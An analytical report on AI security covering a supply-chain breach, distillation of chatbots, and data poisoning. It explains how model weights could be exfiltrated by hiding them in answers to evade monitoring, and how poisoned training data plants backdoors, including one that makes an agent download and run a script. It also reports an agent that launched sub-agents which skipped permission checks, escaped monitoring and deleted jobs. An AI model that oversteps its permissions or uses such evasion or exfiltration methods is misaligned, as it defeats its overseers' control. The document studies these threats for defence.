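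A hacking group called TeamPCP began the break-in by attacking Trivy, a free program that developers use to scan their software for security flaws. That gave the group the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free library for connecting applications to AI services. TeamPCP then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM under its usual name on PyPI, the site where most Python programmers download such libraries.

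The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and a lawsuit against Mercor both date the release of the compromised LiteLLM packages to 27 March 2026. That date must be wrong, because LiteLLM's maintainers announced the compromise on 24 March. The Next Web reports that the packages were online for about 40 minutes, while Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) says only that the code came down "within hours of discovery".

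The response to the malicious LiteLLM versions was fast by the standards of this field. Exposed Ray clusters had intruders for months. But LiteLLM had about 97 million downloads a month, or about 90,000 in 40 minutes at that rate. The malicious versions were probably downloaded less often than that, because many projects specify an older version. The figure also counts downloads rather than companies, and one company's automated systems may download the same library hundreds of times a day.

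### Why removing the package did not undo the loss

The malicious code searched the machine for cloud passwords, database logins, private keys for logging in to other servers, and access keys for AI services. It sent what it found to a web address that looked as if it belonged to LiteLLM. One version ran when a program loaded the library. The other ran whenever Python started, even if the program did not use LiteLLM.

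Deleting the package from PyPI prevented new downloads, but on machines that had already installed it, the code would keep running until someone removed it. The stolen passwords also kept working until their owners replaced them. Suppose the X-ray company's server had installed the library at 10:00 and the code had sent out the patient database's password at 10:01. If PyPI had deleted the library at 10:20, that would have been 19 minutes too late to protect the password.

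To close that opening, a company has to work out which of its machines installed the library, list every credential those machines could read, and replace them all before an attacker uses one. A company can make this much easier in advance by letting each server read only the few credentials it needs, which keeps the list short, and by having credentials expire after an hour, which makes most of them useless before anyone tries them. A company that put its main passwords on every machine has to replace them all at once, possibly interrupting its service, and may not know where all of them are.

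Two other precautions would have worked even earlier in this attack, which started with the use of a security scanner. A server that can connect only to approved addresses could not have sent anything to the fake LiteLLM site. A company that waits a few days before installing new releases would have avoided the 40-minute window. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it relies on somebody else installing the bad version first and noticing the problem.

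### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" that the LiteLLM attack affected. It said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work. It did not answer Fortune's specific questions about Lapsus$, an extortion gang that claimed to have Mercor's data.

Lapsus$ said it had taken as much as four terabytes. According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, this consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded video interviews and identity documents. The Next Web reports the four terabytes as Mercor's finding, but Nolan attributes the figure to the gang. Nolan's attribution seems safer because an extortion gang has a reason to exaggerate. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal support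 tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that the gang had some data, but they give little indication of how much.

The loss that worried AI developers most is also the hardest to confirm. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, wrote that the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers choose their data, the instructions they give to labellers, and parts of their training strategy. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going. Meta's decision shows that it took the risk seriously, but not that it knew its methods had leaked. The files were on Mercor's machines, so a customer like Meta has no logs of its own to check.

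According to a lawsuit filed on 1 April, the Mercor breach exposed more than 40,000 people, including contractors, to identity theft and fraud. The data may include their names and Social Security numbers. The suit alleges that Mercor did not adequately monitor an open-source component it relied on. Thousands of other companies could face the same accusation, because most AI software depends on libraries that its users have never inspected.

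People learned of the Mercor breach within days partly because Lapsus$ wanted them to. An extortion gang has to tell its victim what it has, and Lapsus$ was also trying to auction the data. Other companies that installed the malicious versions but have not faced extortion may have lost nothing, or may have lost data to someone more discreet, such as a competitor or an intelligence service.

### How to copy abilities by asking questions

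The last route, distillation, needs no stolen password or disloyal employee. It means training one model, usually called the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models that are cheaper to run, but using it on someone else's model is disputed.

Suppose a rival wants to copy the model that the X-ray company offers as an online service. The rival collects 100,000 unlabelled chest scans, submits them to the service, and trains its own model on the scans, using the service's answers as labels. The rival never sees the original model's weights, and its own model may have a quite different structure. But if the training works, the rival's model will give similar answers to the original on similar scans, and the rival will not have paid radiologists to label the training scans.

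The student learns more from each question when the answer contains more information. Suppose the service returns probabilities, say 70% pneumonia and 30% healthy. The rival can then train its model to match them by minimizing −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for each diagnosis and q is the student's. This quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the service returns only the word "pneumonia", the answer doesn't show whether the case was clear or doubtful, and the student will generally need more scans to learn the same thing.

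A student model distilled from a chatbot usually trains on the text of its replies. The most useful text is often the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because it shows the method as well as the result. Some developers hide this reasoning from customers or show only a summary. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) described a flaw that the security firm Xint had found in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

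Distillation saves a rival only part of the cost of developing a model. The student model learns only about the kinds of question the rival thought to ask, and for a chatbot it usually has to be a capable model already.

### The warnings of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

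Distillation is hard to spot partly because each account's activity can look normal. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month, which a keen programmer or student might send. Each question could be sensible too, since a rival that wants a model to be good at programming will ask programming questions. The provider can find the evidence only by comparing many accounts, which might share a payment method or send variations of the same prompt at the same hours.

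The three accusations vary in strength. A developer comparing its model with a competitor's will also send the competitor's model many thousands of questions, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are hard to interpret without seeing the prompts. Thirteen million exchanges are much harder to explain as testing. Anthropic also competes with all three companies, and only it could see the accounts.

The White House later took up the complaint, accusing China of industrial-scale distillation and promising to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had run large campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The warning widened the accusation from one developer's models to those of four.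 But if the agencies relied mainly on what the American developers had told them, it adds less independent support than one would expect from three agencies.

None of these figures measures the loss, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how much the copied answers improved the rivals' models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers and comparing the two, which only the rivals can do.

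Asking the questions costs little compared with the research behind the answers. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, the computing would cost about $80,000 at RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens. At 10,000 tokens each, it would cost about $800,000. The real bill would be higher, since providers charge more than their running costs and RAND's figure is for an older model, but it would probably still be small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

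### Theft, breach of contract or competition

*USA* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik, describes the law on distillation as less clear than the law on ordinary trade-secret theft. This is because, under the test from the Ding case, a trade secret has to be secret, and an AI company sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. The weights and training methods may well be secret, but a distiller takes neither. US law also allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. A company can legally buy a competitor's engine and take it apart, and a distiller can argue that it did much the same with a chatbot.

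American developers have two good replies. One is that the distillers lied to get access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a developer there would need false details or a middleman to open an account, and US law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a trade secret. This argument helps only if the distiller obtained something secret. The most likely such secret is reasoning that a provider deliberately hides, so flaws such as the one Xint found also have some legal importance.

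Developers can also rely on contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models, so a distiller who accepted those terms breached them. This is probably the developers' strongest claim, but a limited one. They can close the accounts, and they could sue, but they would need to find the company behind 24,000 false identities and then enforce a judgment abroad. The terms also don't bind someone who never accepted them, such as a developer who trains on a collection of chatbot answers found on the web. Copyright offers little help, because in the United States it generally protects only work with a human author.

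The case for calling it competition is also partly moral. AI developers trained their models on books, articles and code that other people had written, often without asking. Having defended that as fair, they are in an awkward position when they call it theft for someone else to learn from their text. They can answer that a writer's book doesn't compete with a chatbot the way a copied chatbot does, though many writers would disagree.

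Much of the disagreement is over whether the distiller took the answers or the years of research that made them good. The distiller paid for the answers, though it broke the conditions of sale. If it took the research, the loss looks more like the one Google says it suffered, and there is no settled legal term for that yet.

### What a provider can and cannot prevent

A provider can make distillation slower and more expensive by checking who its customers are, limiting how many questions each may ask, looking for groups of accounts that behave alike, and returning less detail with each answer. These measures are easier to include from the start. A service that has let people sign up with only an email address for two years has many customers it cannot identify, and it will lose some of them if it starts asking for proof of identity.

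Each measure also makes the product a little worse for honest customers. A radiologist has good reason to want the probability, because "70% pneumonia" and "99% pneumonia" call for different decisions. If the X-ray company hides the probability to hinder a rival, every hospital loses it too.

Small providers may be better off than large ones here. If the X-ray company has 40 hospital customers, it can sign a contract with each, and it knows roughly how many chest scans a hospital takes in a day, so it would notice a new customer that sent 20,000. But a patient rival with five front companies could collect 100,000 answers in a year by sending about 55 scans a day from each, a normal number for a small clinic. The company's best protection would be to check that each customer is a real clinic or hospital.

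If the company sells scanners with the model inside, it loses even that protection. A buyer can disconnect the machine from the network and run scans through it day and night, and the only log would be on equipment the buyer owns.

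## Theft of model weights and the time available to notice it

Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself and can remove its safeguards, whereas distillation gives a rival only an imitation. But the weights are much harder to steal than the passwords that the malicious LiteLLM code sent out, because a model with 1.8 trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, fills 3.6 terabytes.

The owner of a 3.6-terabyte file of model weights has time to notice a theft if something limits how fast data can leave. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second would transfer the file in 48 minutes. At 100 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 36 days.

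*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) sorts thefts of model weights by speed, which determines how much time the owner has to respond. A thief who controlled 10,000 servers and took a ten-thousandth of the weights from each could finish before anyone reacted. A theft lasting days or weeks gives security staff a chance to intervene, and one lasting years may yield a model that nobody wants any more. It also helps the owner that an inference server does little except multiply matrices and send out text, so other activity should stand out. The thief's main advantage is that the servers must send out answers to an enormous number of customer requests.

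### A formula for the length of a theft

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) quantifies one version of this theft. In its scenario, a thief has broken into a server that runs a chatbot and can read the weights, but is working remotely and must send them out over the network. The owner inspects outgoing traffic, so only what looks like an ordinary answer can leave. The thief therefore opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to those accounts. The theft fails if the owner notices before the last piece is out, because part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

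The number of days the thief needs is

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses them, so the thief must move M × c bits in total. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief uses each day, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data, so the thief moves E × N × s bits per day. If the owner has the same probability p of noticing on any given day, a theft that takes T days has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing unnoticed.

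Brown and colleagues chose values to suit a model like GPT-4. The size of the weights, M, is 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of each answer to carry stolen data. The thief therefore extracts 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 megabytes, and needs 6,000 days, more than 16 years, to take all the weights. If the daily chance of detection, p, is 0.1%, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.999^6000, about one in 400.

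If the thief can compress the weights to 1/32 of their size, the time needed to steal them, T, drops to 187.5 days and the chance of success rises to about 83%. Raising the daily chance of detection, p, from 0.1% to 1% offsets much of this, reducing the thief's chance of success with compressed weights to about 15%.

The kind of output matters even more than compression. Brown and colleagues assume that one generated image takes 1.5 megabytes, which is 50 times as much as the day's ten pages of text. Their estimates for richer services, with the same number of accounts and the same hidden share, give these times:

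| What each user receives in a day | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, one image, 30 minutes of speech and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The video case is hypothetical, and it would require 200,000 accounts to each watch half an hour a day without being noticed. An owner can also design the system to avoid the lower rows of the table. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from the machines that produce sound and pictures and send them to users. The link between the two then needs to carry only text. This would not help with a model that generates the images itself.

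### How far to trust the numbers

At a daily detection chance of 0.1%, the owner would take 1,000 days, on average, to notice an intruder. That is a poor defence, but the cases of Ray and Ding suggest that it is not an unrealistic one. Brown and colleagues call the value "highly situational" and assume that attackers would limit their activity to keep the chance of detection low.

But the formula doesn't represent that behaviour. It keeps p constant whatever the thief does, so 200,000 accounts are no easier to notice than 200, and the thief's best plan is always to go as fast as possible. If p instead rose in proportion to the number of accounts, halving the accounts would double T and halve p, leaving the thief's chance about the same. Only moving less data would improve it, so compression would still help. If the owner's alarms respond only above a certain level of activity, a slow thief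 has a better chance than a fast one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the link between activity and detection. They also left out the computing needed to compress the weights on the owner's machines, which might reveal the theft.

The compression figure is the most doubtful input. Shrinking 16-bit weights to 1/32 of their size leaves half a bit per weight, and the thief must then retrain the model to restore its abilities. The best evidence that this can work comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues compressed it about 14-fold (they say 16-fold), to 1.15 bits per weight, and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits per weight, the closest they came to 1/32 in these tests, it scored 48.4%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the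 model had lost roughly a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

A larger model with 7 billion weights did worse. At 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. A thief would have gained nothing by stealing it, because the uncompressed small model scored higher and is free to download. Part of the drop may be due to retraining on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the small model got. At 3 bits per weight, the 7-billion model scored 65.5%, but an existing compression method did just as well at that size. With that milder compression, the text-only theft in the formula would take about 1,130 days and succeed about 32% of the time.

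The paper's abstract goes further, mentioning compression of up to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The support for this comes from Llama-3-70B, which is ten times larger than the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's weights stayed numerically close to the originals even at a tenth of a bit each, a 160-fold reduction. But Brown and colleagues did not fully test whether the compressed model could still answer questions, and small errors in the weights don't guarantee that it could. Larger models were easier to compress by the same numerical measure. If they also kept more of their ability, their size would give their owners less protection against theft, but the 7-billion-parameter model's exam results don't support that idea.

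Some of the other assumptions overstate how long a theft would take. Providers often run their models at a half or a quarter of full size to save money, so the file a thief finds may already be smaller. Stealing a quarter-size copy would take 1,500 days in the text-only case, and the thief's chance of success would be 22% instead of 0.25%. Ten pages a day is also low for an account that runs a coding assistant. If each account received a hundred pages a day, every text-only theft would take a tenth as long, and the compressed theft would take less than three weeks.

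With this much uncertainty, the formula gives a poor estimate of how long a real theft would take. It is more useful for comparing defences, because it shows which quantity each defence changes and by how much.

It also covers only theft over the network. An engineer inside the building could put 3.6 terabytes on a portable drive, and then neither compression nor the number of accounts would matter.

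### Capping what a server may send

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a server or data centre in a given time. In 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed using one to protect model weights. The operator would let inference servers upload no more than customers need, and would compress the answers to reduce that amount. Brown and colleagues consider this one of the simplest and most effective defences. Their formula already assumes that the network has no more capacity than the service requires. Without a limit, the thief would not need fake accounts.

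A daily cap on outgoing data suits the X-ray company because its reports are small compared with its model. Suppose the model has 100 million weights and fills 200 megabytes, which a thief could copy over an ordinary office connection in seconds. The company's 40 hospitals send in 8,000 scans a day, and each scan gets back a report of about a kilobyte, so the server needs to send out only about 8 megabytes a day. If the company sets the cap at 10 megabytes, a thief who uses only the spare 2 megabytes needs 100 days to copy the model. Copying it faster would crowd out real reports, and the hospitals would call about the missing ones.

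The cap on outbound data works because the server receives large files but sends only short answers. It would fail if the company also used the server to send nightly backups to another site, because the cap would then have to be large enough for a backup, which includes the weights.

A cap helps less for a very large chatbot. Sending 100 million users ten pages each comes to 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the weights in the example. The cap has to let all of that through, including any answers with something hidden in them. The owner also has to watch the total across all servers, not just limit each one, because the thief with 10,000 servers would need only 360 megabytes from each.

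### Re-running the model to check its answers

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a way to reduce the share of each answer that can carry hidden data (s in the formula). Their method relies on the provider being able to rerun its own model and compare the results.

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, the software calculates the probability of every possible token and uses a random number to pick one. A starting value, the seed, determines these random numbers. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce nearly the same text. It won't always be identical, because computers round their calculations, and the rounding can vary with how many requests a server is handling at once.

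In the proposed system, the machine that passes answers to customers logs each prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model then checks a random sample. It calculates how likely each token was, given the seed, and flags any whose likelihood falls below a threshold. To hide data in an answer, a thief has to change tokens, and most changes would be very unlikely under the recorded seed. The thief can still hide a little data by changing tokens only where rounding could explain the difference, but there are few such places. The security team investigates large discrepancies. Checking takes less computation than answering, because the isolated server can process a finished text in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

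Rinberg and colleagues tested this on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. They found that on the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief trying to avoid being flagged would be limited to less than 0.5% of the channel, making a theft take more than 200 times as long.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or one in a hundred, for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or one in ten thousand. If a provider checked a million honest items a day, the higher rate could mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the lower one about 100, which a security team could probably look into.

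The paper's worked example also contains a slip in its units. In the example, a one-terabyte model leaves through "1000Gb" of daily traffic in about a day, or in more than 200 days with checking. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and a terabyte would take eight days at 1,000 gigabits a day. The one-day figure is correct if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes. Checking slows the transfer by a factor of 200 in either unit.

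The 200-day estimate is probably optimistic for another reason. Rinberg and colleagues treat the weights as incompressible, but Brown and colleagues argue that a thief could compress them a great deal. If the model were still useful with its weights compressed to 1/32 of their size, the 200 days would fall to about six.

The slowdown also depends on how much of the outgoing traffic the thief could otherwise use. It is 200-fold for a thief who could use all of it, but Brown and colleagues' formula already limits the thief to a tenth. Reducing s from 0.1 to 0.005 makes that theft take 20 times as long. The compressed, text-only theft would then take 3,750 days instead of 187.5, and its chance of success would fall from 83% to about 2%. This calculation is rough because the two papers measure the hidden share slightly differently, but it suggests that checking answers could undo most of the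 advantage the thief gains from compression.

The guarantee holds only if the thief cannot alter the logs, tamper with the checking server or predict which answers it will sample. Every outgoing message must also belong to an incoming request, and the weights must have no other way out, such as through information carried by the timing of replies or a copy on a developer's laptop. The method adds some risk, because the checking server holds another copy of the weights and the logs contain customers' private questions. A provider that has promised some customers not to keep their data would have to make an exception to that promise or leave their traffic unchecked.

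The same checks also reveal faulty software, because a bug can make a server's answers differ from those the model should give. That gives a provider a reason to pay for the system even if nobody tries to steal the weights. Rinberg and colleagues present the system as a step from SL3 towards SL4 on RAND's scale.

### Marking each copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden label in a model's weights that can help the owner find out, after a theft, where and when a copy was taken. It does not slow the theft. The owner changes selected weights very slightly, in a pattern that only the owner can read, and gives each copy a different label. If a stolen copy turns up, its label identifies the data centre or server it came from.

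Brown and colleagues put a 128-bit watermark, recording a time and place, into one layer of a model. Adding it took a tenth of a second on a single graphics processor. They then trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, as someone adapting a stolen copy might, and could still read the whole watermark without error. They judged watermarking the most attractive of the three changes to weights they studied because it worked and took little computation.

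That test was much gentler than the theft the same paper describes. There, compression first replaced the exact values of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights with approximations, and restoring the model then took a billion tokens of retraining, more than 800 times as many as the watermark test used. Brown and colleagues say they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the label. The owner also needs the stolen file to read the label, so a thief who ran the model privately, or sold only its answers, would never have to reveal the weights.

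Their other two changes did less. Training a model so that its weights are harder to compress would lengthen the 187.5-day theft by only 3% to 10%, or 6 to 19 days. The second change was to rearrange the weights at intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. The researchers could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

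### How well the leading developers protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop organised criminals but not capable governments. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

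Other outlets repeated the story without adding much evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the rating as at or just below level three, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below that level. Faisal notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

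Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair because a rating depends on details that outsiders can't easily see, such as how many people can read the weights and whether a second person has to approve access. But the company's own description of its security is close to the rating.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the risk report Anthropic published that month, the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no leading developer, including itself, meets that higher standard.

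The exclusion of insiders matters to the rating because SL3 is also supposed to stop malicious insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3, despite the similar name, is a separate standard that the company wrote for itself. It originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Even someone with full access to a company's systems could reasonably rate it just below SL3 if its protections may fail against a skilled employee.

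Anthropic lists ten controls on access to its weights, the first of which limits outgoing data. It also requires two people to approve access to the weights, allows only approved programs to run, and makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour. Six of the ten controls have caveats that the company removed from the public version. It doesn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely the limit on outgoing data applies.

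Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder because it rents computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others, and its models are becoming more valuable. Stealing the weights may also become more attractive as Anthropic makes distillation more difficult and checks its customers' identities more strictly. In its risk report, the company promises "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, which it plans to complete before its models greatly speed up AI research (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*).

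Both developers are also preparing for spies among their employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its staff. Anthropic told investors that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Egress limits and answer checking do little against such employees, which is one reason for the rule that two people must approve access.

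Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers' spending on security did not match what they say about the dangers of their models. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require them to.

### The record so far

As of early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the weights of one of its closed models. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since one can go unnoticed. Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023, copies of Meta's LLaMA appeared on public file-sharing networks about a week after Meta began giving the model to approved researchers. No egress limit would have prevented that, because the recipients had permission to download the files.

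A recent incident shows how an intruder might reach the point where the formula starts. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). A break-in falls far short of copying the complete weights, but if three people at a small firm can break in, a government agency presumably can too.

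Anthropic's August report describes another incident, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and none of Anthropic's automated monitoring covered them. The company found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake. If it had copied files instead, every job would have kept running. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but ai.rud.is reports that monitoring on sensitive clusters still has gaps.

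In April 2026 Anthropic also learned that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. They could reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors could only query the models, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic heard about the access from an outsider, as Google did in Ding's case. It cut off the access within 90 minutes, but by then the route had been open for several weeks. On Brown and colleagues' figures, that would be too short to steal the weights of a text-only service, but more than enough to steal a compressed copy from a service that also sends images.

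## How poisoned training data plants hidden behaviour

Data poisoning changes how a model works, unlike stealing its weights. It can also require much less access, because training data comes partly from web pages that strangers can edit and from contractors the developer has never met.

### Three points of entry

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents (the corpus), mostly public web pages. During fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions, to make it useful. An attacker can poison the data for either stage or alter the finished model's weights directly.

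An attacker poisons pretraining data by publishing or editing web pages and waiting for a developer's crawler to collect them. The developer filters out spam and duplicates and adds the rest to the corpus. A tampered copy stays in the corpus even if an editor corrects the page the day after the crawler's visit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining corpus.

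Fine-tuning data is harder for attackers to reach because developers usually select or commission it privately. An attacker might be one of the contractors who write it, or might tamper with a public dataset that the developer downloads. Attackers can also fine-tune a free model and publish the result under an attractive description. The X-ray company runs this risk because it starts from an image model that someone else trained.

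Altering finished weights requires permission to overwrite the file. A compromised account or storage system could provide it, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). The storage key that Microsoft researchers posted on GitHub gave strangers that permission for almost three years.

### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

At each training step, software compares the model's predictions for a batch of documents with the words that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more likely. Suppose a few hundred documents contain an odd string of characters, always followed by gibberish. Each time one of them comes up, the adjustment makes gibberish more likely after that string, and with enough repetitions the string becomes a trigger for gibberish.

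It might seem that a large corpus would dilute the poison. If ρ is the poisoned share of the corpus, training reduces the average error

L = (1 − ρ) × L_clean + ρ × L_poisoned

where L_clean and L_poisoned are the model's average errors on clean and poisoned documents. When ρ is one in a million, the second term looks negligible. But the clean documents do not contain the trigger, so the model can get better at predicting the poisoned documents without getting worse at the clean ones. Little in the clean text works against the association.

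If that is right, an attack's success depends on how many adjustments the poisoned documents cause, and so more on their number than on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. When they packed many poisoned documents into the same batch, which leaves fewer separate adjustments, the model needed more of these documents to learn the backdoor. Clean text still has some effect, since long training on clean data alone gradually weakened one of their backdoors.

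A poisoned model passes tests that lack the trigger because its answers to them depend on what it learned from clean documents.

### What 250 documents did

Souly and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

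One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 planted it in models of every size tested, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight one. The researchers measured success by how much more unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale means noticeably damaged text, and every model poisoned with 250 documents showed an increase of more than 200.

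The planted behaviour was nearly harmless, since all the model did was write gibberish when the trigger appeared. Someone who knew the trigger could put it on a web page and spoil a chatbot's summary of that page, but the user would notice immediately. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into a product, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

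In a smaller experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model was trained on. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Complying with harmful requests is more serious than producing gibberish, but planting that behaviour this way requires access to the fine-tuning data.

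### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a dangerous behaviour. They trained models to work as agents, which carry out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer. When the trigger appeared, the poisoned agent would download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, this one fixed command can make the agent do anything it has permission to do.

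Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then gave each model three rounds of further training on clean data: examples of good answers and commands, comparisons between safer and less safe answers, and practice on automatically scored computer tasks. Souly and colleagues left out this further training, although Hu and colleagues cite their study as if it had been included.

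The developer's clean training left the backdoor in place and made it easier to use. By the researchers' main measure, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model averaged only 30.2% straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The rate was 92.0% after the first round of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the hidden behaviour. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all three rounds of training, they began their answers with the right command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. None of the poisoned models produced the malicious command on those test questions, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on other requests without the trigger.

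### What the 92% counts

The researchers tried each of about 1,000 test requests 32 times and counted it as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. They also reported the average success rate for single attempts, which is much lower. They tested two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target's computers.

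| Trigger and model size | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Unusual string, 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Unusual string, 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Unusual string, 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

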